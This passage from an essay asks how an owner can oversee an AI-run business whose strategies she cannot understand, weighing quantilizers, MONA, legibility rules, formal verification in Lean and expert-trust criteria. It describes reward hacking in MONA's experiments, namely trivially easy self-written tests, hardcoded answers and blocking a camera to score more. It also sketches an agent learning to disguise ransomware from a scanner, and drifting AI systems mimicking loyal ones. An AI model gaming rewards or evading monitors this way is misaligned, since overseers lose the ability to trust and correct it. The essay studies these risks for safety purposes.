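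The evidence for the bug is good, since Campbell helped build the machine, although he was speaking about fifteen years later. Kasparov's reading of the move comes secondhand, from a friend. The evidence is much weaker for the popular ending, in which the rook move unnerved Kasparov so badly that he resigned the second game in a position he could probably have drawn, and then lost the match. That ending relies on a guess about his state of mind, and his own public complaints were about a different move, in the second game, which he thought too human for a computer.

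AlphaGo's errors after Lee Sedol's move 78, in the fourth game of their match, are better documented. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the program's value network still gave it about a 70 percent chance of winning when it made the first error, and that the figure plunged only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that the professionals watching correctly judged pointless. Programs that maximize their chance of winning often play this way from a lost position, because they can then win only if the opponent overlooks something obvious. A spectator who had learned from move 37, three days earlier, that AlphaGo's strange moves could be good might have looked for hidden depth in these moves too.

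AlphaGo's objective was as perfectly specified in game 4 as in game 2, but in game 4 it misjudged how well it was doing in a position unlike most of those it had trained on. So even an owner whose organization's goals match hers exactly has some reason to be wary when it faces an unfamiliar situation, and its confidence should not reassure her much.

People remember move 37 far better than these blunders. Marc Lanctot recalled that there were even T-shirts of it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 strange moves, of which 20 are brilliant, 180 are harmful and 800 make no difference. Ten years later, people still tell stories about ten of the brilliant moves and five of the harmful ones. Someone judging by those stories would think that two in three strange moves are brilliant, when the true figure is one in fifty, or one in ten if the moves that made no difference are excluded.

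The same selection affects the other famous successes. Libratus's overbets and Diplodocus's navy became well known because they won. A company that bets everything on an odd plan and fails usually closes, and its managers seldom publish an account of it. But the stories that favor suspicion are selected too. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes because each was surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often a strange strategy is a hack. For that, the owner would need a record of all the strange plans that systems like hers had produced, including the dull ones, and nobody has compiled one.

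### A price on strangeness

Without that record, she might still want to limit the harm a strange plan could do. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016).

A quantilizer starts from a baseline that people trust, such as the probabilities with which competent human managers take different actions. It ranks the actions by their score on the objective and keeps the top-ranked ones, whose baseline probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer behaves like the baseline. As *q* shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

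The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Actions outside the top fraction are never chosen. Each action inside it becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline. If *p(a)* is the baseline probability of action *a*, and *h(a)* is the harm it does, which is never less than zero, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p(a)h(a)*,

and the sum on the right is just the baseline's own expected harm. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful or why, which is what makes the result attractive to an owner who cannot follow her organization's reasons.

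Suppose the best available move has a baseline probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure Google gave for move 37. With *q* set at 0.01, the quantilizer plays that move 1 percent of the time, because 0.0001 divided by 0.01 is 0.01. The rest of the time it plays another move from the best hundredth of human moves. Its expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's. The quantilizer plays the best move every time only if *q* falls to 0.0001, which raises the limit to 10,000 times the baseline's harm. If an ordinary manager's decision does an average of $5 of unnoticed damage, the two limits are $500 and $50,000.

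The $50,000 figure is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that a one-in-ten-thousand move is 10,000 times as dangerous as a normal one. Expected damage would reach $50,000 only if all the harm in the baseline came from a single rare action that did $50,000 of damage, and that action also had the highest score. If harm were unrelated to the score, the expected damage would stay at about $5 however small *q* became, and if harmful plans usually scored badly, it would be lower.

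The evidence on reward hacking gives a reason to expect some connection between strange strategies and bad ones. Eating the yellow mold was rare in NetHack, and it scored extremely well because the scoring was broken. An owner whose objective has flaws like that should expect a disproportionate number of bad plans among her highest-scoring ones. How many depends on how flawed the objective is, and she cannot judge that from a plan's rarity.

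Quantilizers also have trouble with strange strategies. If the baseline contains only what human retailers have done, a refrigerated warehouse for a kitchenware chain has a probability of zero, and the quantilizer will never select it, whatever the value of *q*. The limit on harm also applies only to a single choice. When a system makes a series of choices this way and the harm depends on the whole series, the factors of 1/*q* multiply, so two steps at *q* = 0.01 can allow up to 10,000 times the baseline's harm. The owner could treat a complete nine-year plan as one choice, but she would then need a trustworthy baseline for nine-year plans.

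She could instead take her baseline from stronger planners. KataGo gives move 37 a probability of about a quarter. If the move had the highest score, a quantilizer based on KataGo could play it every time at *q* = 0.25, with expected harm at most four times the baseline's. In business, that limit would be useful only if she knew how much harm the stronger planners do, and they would be as hard for her to judge as the warehouse is.

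## The view that only strategies principals can follow should be carried out

The owner of the kitchenware shops could ask whether she can follow the reasons for a plan, rather than how odd it is. Under this rule, the organization carries out only legible strategies, meaning those the principals understand well enough to judge in advance. A legible strategy can still be very strange. If the system had explained in two pages why a kitchenware chain needs cold storage, the plan could go ahead however many flags it raised.

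The simplest way to apply the rule is to let the system plan freely and have the owner veto any plan she can't follow. But the system will then choose each plan on grounds other than whether she can follow it, and will need an explanation that gets her to approve it. If it learns from her vetoes, it may become better at writing reasons she accepts, whether or not they had anything to do with its choice.

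MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the rule during training instead. It is meant to produce a system that never has a reason to look for plans its overseers would not endorse. The system is trained to optimize only one step at a time, and the people who judge each step consider its long-term consequences.

### From ordinary training to MONA

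In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer actions that led to high rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. In state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

*r(s, a)* + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where *r(s, a)* is the reward for the present step, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the next two, E means the expected value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The second part of the sum lets the agent learn long plans, including plans that nobody else understands.

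In the accounting trick, the system gets suppliers to raise their list prices and then fills a warehouse with overvalued stock. If the higher prices cost $20,000 to arrange and the stock later adds $300,000 to the books, ordinary training that doesn't discount later rewards credits the first step with $280,000, so the system learns to take it.

One-step optimization drops the second part of the sum and maximizes *r(s, a)* alone. The first step of the trick now scores minus $20,000, so the system has no reason to take it. Unfortunately, it also has no reason to order Christmas stock, which costs money in October and brings in nothing until December.

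MONA fills that gap with a second reward, which the overseer sets. The agent maximizes

*r*ᴵ*(s, a)* + *r*ᴬ*(s, a)*,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the Christmas stock costs $50,000 and the owner expects it to bring in $80,000, ordering it scores $30,000. If she sees only $5,000 of future benefit in the supplier deal, the deal scores minus $15,000. She can block the trick without knowing that it exists, because she sees no good reason for its first step.

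Her approval must depend only on how useful a step looks beforehand. She may ask the system to explain itself or pay for months of research, but she may not wait for the accounts. If she raised her approval of the supplier deal after seeing the books improve, the reward would again include the $300,000. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the task and based approval on the result, reward hacking returned. They see a similar danger in prediction markets. Traders who spotted the trick would bet on higher reported profits without disclosing it, and the owner would take the price as an endorsement.

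The MONA paper also proves that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action gains nothing in training by influencing later states or rewards, but still gains by influencing the approval of its current step. The agent therefore has a reason to make a proposal look better than it is. The paper argues that such single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually do less damage, provided the steps are small enough to judge.

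Removing an agent's incentive for a behavior doesn't rule the behavior out. A step that looks sensible on its own may happen to set up a hack that the agent can complete in one more step. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that an agent might acquire long-term goals its rewards never encouraged, and then choose a single action that commits its future self to them.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

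In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, and another copy of the model graded whether each was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. It then wrote a program and earned most of its reward by passing its own tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

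Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were far too easy. For example, one problem asks whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests use such triangles, a program that always answers "true" will pass them. The model's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests, although it received the same feedback. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind.

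The remaining weakness showed up here too. Farquhar and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the right answer to each test. That takes only one step, so MONA does nothing to discourage it. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this.

In the second experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. The run ends when a camera detects the box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, the run continues and it can sink both. A six-move run that sinks one box as intended would earn 0.94, while a twenty-move run that blocks the camera and sinks both would earn 1.80. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan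 further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning horizon gave good performance without hacking.

Both tests are small, and Camera Dropbox favored the method because the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already did the job properly. The overseer therefore knew the right strategy from the start. The owner of the shops has no such agent to consult about refrigeration.

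Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing that perfect approval with something an overseer might really have. Heath first confirmed from the MONA team's released data that the ordinary agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time, while the MONA agent hacked 0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then trained two simple models on examples, one to predict intended behavior and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

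That agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. More training might have made it competent or taught it to block the camera. The approval also came partly from a model trained to recognize hacking, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it.

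### The price, and the advice to wait

MONA agents can outperform the people who approve their steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent will do at least as well as a human expert if the approval for each action equals what the expert could achieve by taking over afterward. The agent may also work faster and on a larger scale than people can, or find a new strategy and explain it.

A system trained with MONA will not learn very good strategies that its overseers can't see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues openly accept this drawback, writing that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Few professionals would have approved that move, a fifth-line shoulder hit, beforehand. Fan Hui might have, after his months of practice against AlphaGo. How much an organization loses under this rule therefore depends heavily on who approves its strategies.

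In early 2025, the team behind MONA advised developers not to use it on the systems of the time. Those systems could do only limited harm, and their developers could probably detect a hack and correct the reward before it did serious damage. The team's clarifications three months later did not change that advice. The core team moved on to other projects and said it would welcome others testing MONA on more realistic tasks.

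Farquhar and colleagues expected the advice to become outdated. In their example, an agent trained to make money on a computer starts sending ransomware. A basic scanner catches it, and the developers train the agent against the scanner. Ordinary reinforcement learning may then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because the overseer would not see compressing the code as any more useful. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria. They would consider MONA even for an earlier system if its developers could not tolerate rare, disguised failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

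### Legibility as a governance principle

A weaker form of the rule appears in a list of ten principles for managing AI agents. The list came out of a May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore, attended by researchers, companies and government institutes. Under the legibility principle, developers should present an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. A log from which an expert could reconstruct every action would not be enough. The companies that deploy agents should decide which important decisions to bring to users' attention as they happen.

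The principle requires an explanation, but it doesn't require anyone to stop an agent whose explanation they can't follow. Another principle, on human oversight, recommends approval for risky or irreversible actions and lets organizations relax it as an agent proves reliable. Under both principles, the owner could receive a clear-looking summary of the warehouse plan, fail to understand it and approve the plan anyway. She might do so out of habit, since people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by an AI system's decision a right to have its main elements explained, but only after the decision has been made.

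The Singapore principles also leave out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, which is the case the owner fears most. The research agenda from the same meeting covers this case, describing AI behavior that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. That weakens the argument for waiting, which depends on developers usually being able to notice when something has gone wrong.

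### The kitchenware shops under the rule

Suppose the owner now applies the full rule to her system's three proposals. One proposal is to drop the best-selling pans, and the system shows her why. Each pan a customer keeps earns $6, but one in five comes back, and each return costs $40. For every five pans sold, the shops earn $24 on the four that customers keep and lose $40 on the one returned. She checks the returns herself and approves the proposal.

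The small suppliers offer a 3 percent discount for payment 60 days early. Borrowing the money at 9 percent a year costs about 1.5 percent over 60 days, so she keeps about half the discount and approves that too. But if the suppliers are also raising their list prices in exchange, the reasons she followed so easily were incomplete, and she has approved the first half of the accounting trick.

She refuses the nine-year lease because she can't tell from several hundred pages of forecasts what the warehouse is for. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that each step be the largest one the overseer can judge accurately, so she might ask for a smaller proposal. The system suggests renting a cold room for six months at $15,000. This limits what she can lose, but she still doesn't know why a kitchenware company needs refrigeration, so under the rule she should refuse it as well.

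If her company is worth $20 million and the warehouse would have doubled that, refusing it cost her $20 million that will never appear in her accounts. She may have lost something on the approved proposals too. Perhaps the system proposed dropping the pans to free shelf space for what the warehouse would hold. In that case, she is carrying out two-thirds of a plan that made sense only as a whole. She should have asked which proposals depended on the others before approving any.

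### The cost of having to explain

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the main objection to the rule in *Transparency is Surveillance*, although the essay is about human experts. When outsiders oversee experts, the experts have to justify what they do to people who lack their training. Many of their real reasons make no sense without that training. Some are trained intuitions that even the expert can't put into words, as when a pediatrician sees at a glance that a baby needs urgent care. Oversight therefore pressures experts to find reasons that outsiders will accept, which distorts what they say and do.

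In the mildest case, experts who must justify their actions publicly act as before and invent a justification. Closer oversight makes them give up actions they can't justify publicly. In the worst case, they adopt the public justification as their goal. Critics in the US Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts of mishandling money because the plays it funded had sold too few tickets. The agency could have defended a play as groundbreaking, but a politician with no training in theater could not have told whether that defense was sound or a cover for favoritism. Nguyen describes how an agency in this position might first rule out plays that would sell badly, and later start choosing plays because they would sell.

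The US Army Corps of Engineers went through a similar change. According to the historian Theodore Porter, whose research Nguyen draws on, for over a century the Corps chose its projects by weighing many kinds of value. It turned to cost-benefit analysis when Congress kept accusing it of favoring some districts. The new method was easier to check, but it tended to leave out whatever had no price.

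The owner's system could suffer each of these distortions. If she only vetoes plans, the system may invent reasons for them. MONA is designed to give up actions that the overseer can't justify. This goes further than the oversight of human experts, because the pediatrician acquired her intuitions before anyone asked her to explain them, while a MONA agent may never acquire the corresponding skill. The agent may also learn to propose whatever the owner likes to approve, like the arts agency choosing plays for their ticket sales.

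Most of the damage in Nguyen's cases came from crude measures that a distracted public could read quickly, such as the share of its money a charity spends on overhead. The owner, by contrast, is one person with a strong interest in the answer, who can spend a week on a proposal or hire someone who understands refrigeration. That would help if she lacks time, but it would help less if the plan depends on a concept that nobody has. Whether explanation can supply such a concept is a separate question.

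Nguyen does not want to abolish oversight. Close scrutiny is most justified when experts are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful, and most harmful when careless overseers scrutinize skilled, well-meaning experts. The owner can be careful, but she can't tell which kind of expert she has. Nguyen sees no neat solution, only "painful compromise".

### When lost upside is cheaper than hidden harm

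Defenders of the rule can grant the whole objection and reply that good plans forgone cost less than bad plans nobody notices. Whether they are right depends on a comparison the owner can set out. Let *p* be the share of plans she can't follow that would harm her, *H* the average loss from those, and *G* the average gain from the rest, compared with the best plan she can follow. Refusing them all is better than approving them all when

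*pH* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Suppose a good plan gains her $2 million and a bad one loses her $100,000 a month. If she would notice the loss within two months and could stop it, a bad plan costs her $200,000, and she should refuse only if more than about 91 percent of such plans are bad. If she would not notice for the nine years of the lease, a bad plan costs her $10.8 million, and she should refuse if more than about 16 percent are bad.

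The reply is strongest where harm stays hidden, keeps growing or can't be undone, and where the plans the owner can follow are nearly as good as the others. It is weak for a trial in one shop that she could reverse next week. The early 2025 advice to wait rested on much the same reasoning, since developers could still catch most hacks. The owner does not know *p*, but she can calculate how large it would have to be, and she can reduce the harm from a bad plan by improving her chances of noticing it.

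Refusing to carry out a strategy can also do harm. A military unit under attack may have minutes to act on a defensive plan that its commanders can't follow, and waiting may be its worst option. A retailer has more time, but if a rival lets its own system act without restriction and that system is loyal, the careful owner may lose her customers. Farquhar and colleagues hope that a coalition will agree to use designs that don't maximize performance, which they call a gamble. The owner of forty shops can't assemble such a coalition, but a regulator could impose the rule on all her competitors.

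## The view that a strategy can be checked without being understood

Under the legibility rule, the owner of the kitchenware shops refuses every plan she can't understand. The rule is too strict if she can check a plan without understanding it, as people often do. An airline passenger can't assess a pilot's decisions, but she can see whether the plane has landed in the right city.

### Knowing the end but not the moves

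Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out one version of this idea in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a greater-than-human intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict them, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program improves, people become more confident about the final result even though they are less sure of its next move.

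Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave a 1 percent chance, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move is probably better than the best one you could find, and your position is worse than you thought.

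An anomaly detector would give a superhuman move and a random one the same reading. If a bug did pick Deep Blue's puzzling rook move at random in 1997, Kasparov was facing a random player for that one move.

A surprising plan from a very capable system is good news for the owner if the system is working for her, but otherwise she is in the position of Deep Blue's opponent. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. Yudkowsky suggests that an observer can sometimes infer an agent's goal from the results it keeps producing. But if the shops' profits and size both grew for two years, those results fit both a system pursuing profit and one pursuing size.

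### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A second argument is that people can check the answer itself without knowing how anyone found it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 could try the prime numbers in order, but would fail 23 times before reaching 89. Someone who is told that the answer is 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

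Some business problems have the same structure. Suppose a delivery van can carry 100 cubic feet and 800 pounds. A box of pots takes up 2 cubic feet, weighs 10 pounds and earns $30. A box of knives takes up 1 cubic foot, weighs 10 pounds and earns $20. The system proposes 20 boxes of pots and 60 of knives, which earn $1,800, and tells the owner that no other load would earn more.

She could test thousands of other loads, or the system could give her two prices, $10 per cubic foot and $1 per pound. At those prices, the space and weight a box of pots uses cost $30, which is what the box earns. A box of knives uses $20 worth and earns $20. So no load can earn more than the van's whole capacity costs, which is 100 × $10 + 800 × $1 = $1,800. The proposed load earns that much.

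The two prices are a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that some optimization problems produce such certificates, so a phone may be able to confirm a solution that took a powerful computer to find. But checking the answer this way assumes that the $30 and the $20 are correct. If customers return half the pots, another load would be better, and the owner could not learn that from the prices.

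*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, the owner should expect her system to be better at loading vans than at choosing nine-year leases. Mathematics now has a striking example of a solution that was easier to check than to find, though some critics deny that checking is easier in general.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

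In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

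The Lean code ran to 17 million lines, so a person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. But Lean works with formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer can do this without understanding why the proof works. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of the checking programs had needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

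People still had to trust a few things, beginning with the statement being proved. In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis takes up about one line, built on definitions that experts have vetted. Somebody has to confirm that this line matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and mistakes are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, but Lean counts 0 among these numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

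Lean would reject any proof of that statement. A reader is in more danger when the code correctly proves a weaker statement than the reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of those papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary.

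A proof's axioms, or starting assumptions, also matter, because a proof could assume the hard part. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, it listed only the three that are standard in Lean.

The checker itself could still be wrong. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved. Lean's users guard against such bugs by running several independently written checkers, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof could exploit this bug and a different bug in a second checker at the same time. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without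 being asked to.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For the riskiest cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement separately, software build the proof in isolation, and outside checkers examine an exported copy. Under that procedure, Claude's motives make no difference to whether the proof is valid, and the owner of the shops would like the same kind of guarantee.

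Understanding of the proof has come more slowly than its certification. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers that had reached 265 pages the day after the certification. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but did not fully prove any of them.

### What the owner cannot write down

No checker could certify that the warehouse is good for the owner, because she cannot state what "good for her" means in a line of code. If she tried "the highest profit over three years", the system could meet it by putting off all repairs until the fourth year, a flaw rather like the forgotten zero. Probably only the owner will look for such flaws in her instructions, whereas hundreds of mathematicians can look for them in a famous conjecture.

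Lean also has a complete set of rules and rejects any step that breaks them, but no set of rules covers everything a supplier, a rival or a court might do in response to the warehouse.

A business also doesn't operate in a closed world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A business owner can't be sure that a system able to sign contracts will stay within similar limits. A rise in interest rates can also ruin a lease that was sound when it was signed, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

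### Limits the owner can check exactly

The owner can still check parts of the strategy exactly, and the simplest to check is spending. Skyfall's policy engine already compares each action with an owner's limits, and engineers can make the rules very reliable. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. But the owner has to choose her rule carefully. If she requires approval for any contract above $100,000, the system can sign ten contracts for $90,000 each without approval, so the limit should cover the total.

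Some legal constraints are nearly as exact. She can confirm that the company has a license to store food, or that every wage is above the legal minimum. But she would need a lawyer to judge whether a deal with a competitor illegally restricts trade.

She can check solvency with arithmetic once she has chosen her assumptions. Suppose the lease costs $600,000 a year, and the shops bring in $1.5 million a year after all other costs. If the warehouse earns nothing and the shops' surplus falls by half, she still has $750,000 a year to pay the rent. So she can tell, without knowing what the warehouse is for, that the lease wouldn't cause bankruptcy in that scenario, though she can't rule out a worse one.

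She can also check how much it would cost to change her mind. Nine years' rent comes to $5.4 million, but if the landlord lets her leave after two years for a $200,000 fee, she can limit her cost to $1.4 million. Suppose again that a good plan would gain her $2 million. Without the exit, she should refuse the lease if more than about 27 percent of such plans are bad. The exit raises that threshold to about 59 percent, provided she can recognize a bad plan within two years. Ending the lease won't bring back customers who left when the system dropped the best-selling pans.

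Limits like these cap how much she can lose from a plan, but a plan can stay within all of them and still not serve her interests. A system whose goals are drifting from hers might keep to its budget for nine years while using it for its own ends.

### Judging the expert instead of the plan

If the owner cannot check the rest of the plan, she can try to judge the planner. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when she has no time to become an expert. Suppose the owner hires a second AI system, and it advises against the warehouse. Goldman would have her consider the two systems' arguments, interests and track records, how many other experts agree with each, and how appraisers rate them.

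Goldman was writing about people. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), replying to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. The owner doesn't have to settle that dispute to ask whether each kind of evidence still works for an AI.

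She may be unable to assess the two systems' claims about refrigeration, but she can watch them debate. If her system answers every objection while its rival leaves several unanswered, Goldman would count that as some evidence that her system knows more. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing much. Such replies are even weaker evidence when they come from current AI systems, which can produce them on almost any subject. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who knew little about AI gave deliberately misleading AI explanations an average trust score of 4.72. AI experts gave the misleading explanations 4.21 and honest ones only 4.59. Showing the system's reasoning may not help either, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning encourages people to defer.

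Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and proves that their agreement adds nothing. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the warehouse is good for her, and her system endorses 80 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. Its endorsement should raise her estimate to 80 percent. Endorsement by a second, equally accurate adviser whose mistakes were unrelated to the system's should raise it to 94 percent. Endorsement by a copy of the system would leave it at 80 percent, as would endorsement by an adviser that agreed with the system equally often whether the system was right or wrong.

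Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that non-independent agreement is not always worthless, and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. A human follower's agreement may count for something if the follower chose the guru carefully, but a copy of a model has made no such choice. Even models from different companies may share training data and therefore mistakes, so a dozen AI advisers who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

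Ratings and credentials have the same weakness because, as Goldman points out, they too rest on agreement among experts. AI has the advantage that an evaluator can put the same model through thousands of test cases, far more than a human consultant would agree to. But evaluators can grade only what they know how to judge, and the rating may no longer apply after the developer updates the model or the organization rewrites its procedures.

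Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person could not have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The owner could ask both systems for dated forecasts, such as how many restaurants will ask about cold storage by March. Of the novice's kinds of evidence, track records are probably the most useful when the experts are AIs, because a system can make hundreds of forecasts in a month. But a good record in selling pans may not carry over to refrigeration.

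Evidence about interests loses the most value when the expert is an AI system. Friedberg and colleagues, whom Goldman cites, compared studies of new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. They found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The owner can find out whether a human consultant takes commission from the landlord, or whether an AI developer earns more when her company spends more. But the system has no salary or shares for her to look up, and its goals are what she is trying to find out. The other four kinds of evidence mostly concern how much an expert knows, and a system whose goals have drifted may be as competent in refrigeration as an aligned one.

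## The view that no check survives a large enough gap

The owner's spending limits and dated forecasts help her because she can tell when the system breaks a limit or gets a forecast wrong. On the most pessimistic view, such checks work only while the system is not too far ahead of her, because a much more capable one could pass every test she knew how to set, whether or not it was serving her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the bleakest version of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was writing about AI that could kill everyone, but several of his points also apply to an AI-run company. People can't go through all the alternatives to a plan, because the AI considers options they don't think of. Its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand. And a plan that people could not have made probably relies on something they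 didn't know, so they can't work out from their own knowledge where it leads.

His example is an air conditioner. Someone from the 13th century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time. He could switch it on and feel the cold air, but he would learn only that the machine cools. Many early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and someone who had never heard of refrigerants would not think to look for a leak.

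Yudkowsky asks whether people could understand all of a plan's effects in advance, which is a high standard. Owners don't understand all the effects of a human manager's plan either, and they only need to know whether the plan is good enough.

### Why checking can be harder than making

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that buyers usually know even that. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched any one thing in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for.

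Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who he believes thinks solutions are generally easy to check. The two had argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the window while warm air leaks in to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze at the vent and may never notice the leak.

Only some problems, like loading the delivery van, have correct answers that can be checked quickly. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking can be harder than making because a checker has to deal with whatever they are given, while a maker can stay within what they understand.

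Waiting for the result may not help much. A comment under Wentworth's essay describes a project that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of making a mistake, the project fails 63 percent of the time. A failure raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake from 1 percent to only 1.6 percent. If the warehouse is one of many parts that all have to work, the owner will learn very little about it from a bad year.

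Other commenters reply that a buyer needs a refrigerator worth its price, not the best one possible, and that a reviewer can send back anything she can't follow. She won't send back work she wrongly believes she has understood. Still, Wentworth's refrigerator keeps his food cold. Its maker had no reason to fix flaws he wouldn't notice, which leads to mediocre goods but not to betrayal.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

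The pessimistic case combines four claims:

- The owner cannot trace the consequences of the organization's plans.
- Every sign she can read looks the same whether the organization is serving her or has drifted.
- A drifting organization would deliberately imitate a loyal one.
- By the time she notices the harm, she cannot undo it.

A pessimist needs only the claim about signs to conclude that she can't tell service from betrayal. Being unable to trace consequences isn't enough, since Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before people understood it. Wentworth thinks checking is hard in general, but the pessimist's conclusion requires only that it be hard to check whom the organization serves.

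The claim about signs is strong. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance of drift, then finds an unexplained payment. If drifting organizations make such payments three times as often as loyal ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her estimate should rise to 25 percent. If both kinds make them equally often, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 10 percent. The pessimist is right only if the ratio is close to 1 for every sign the owner could find, and for all of them together.

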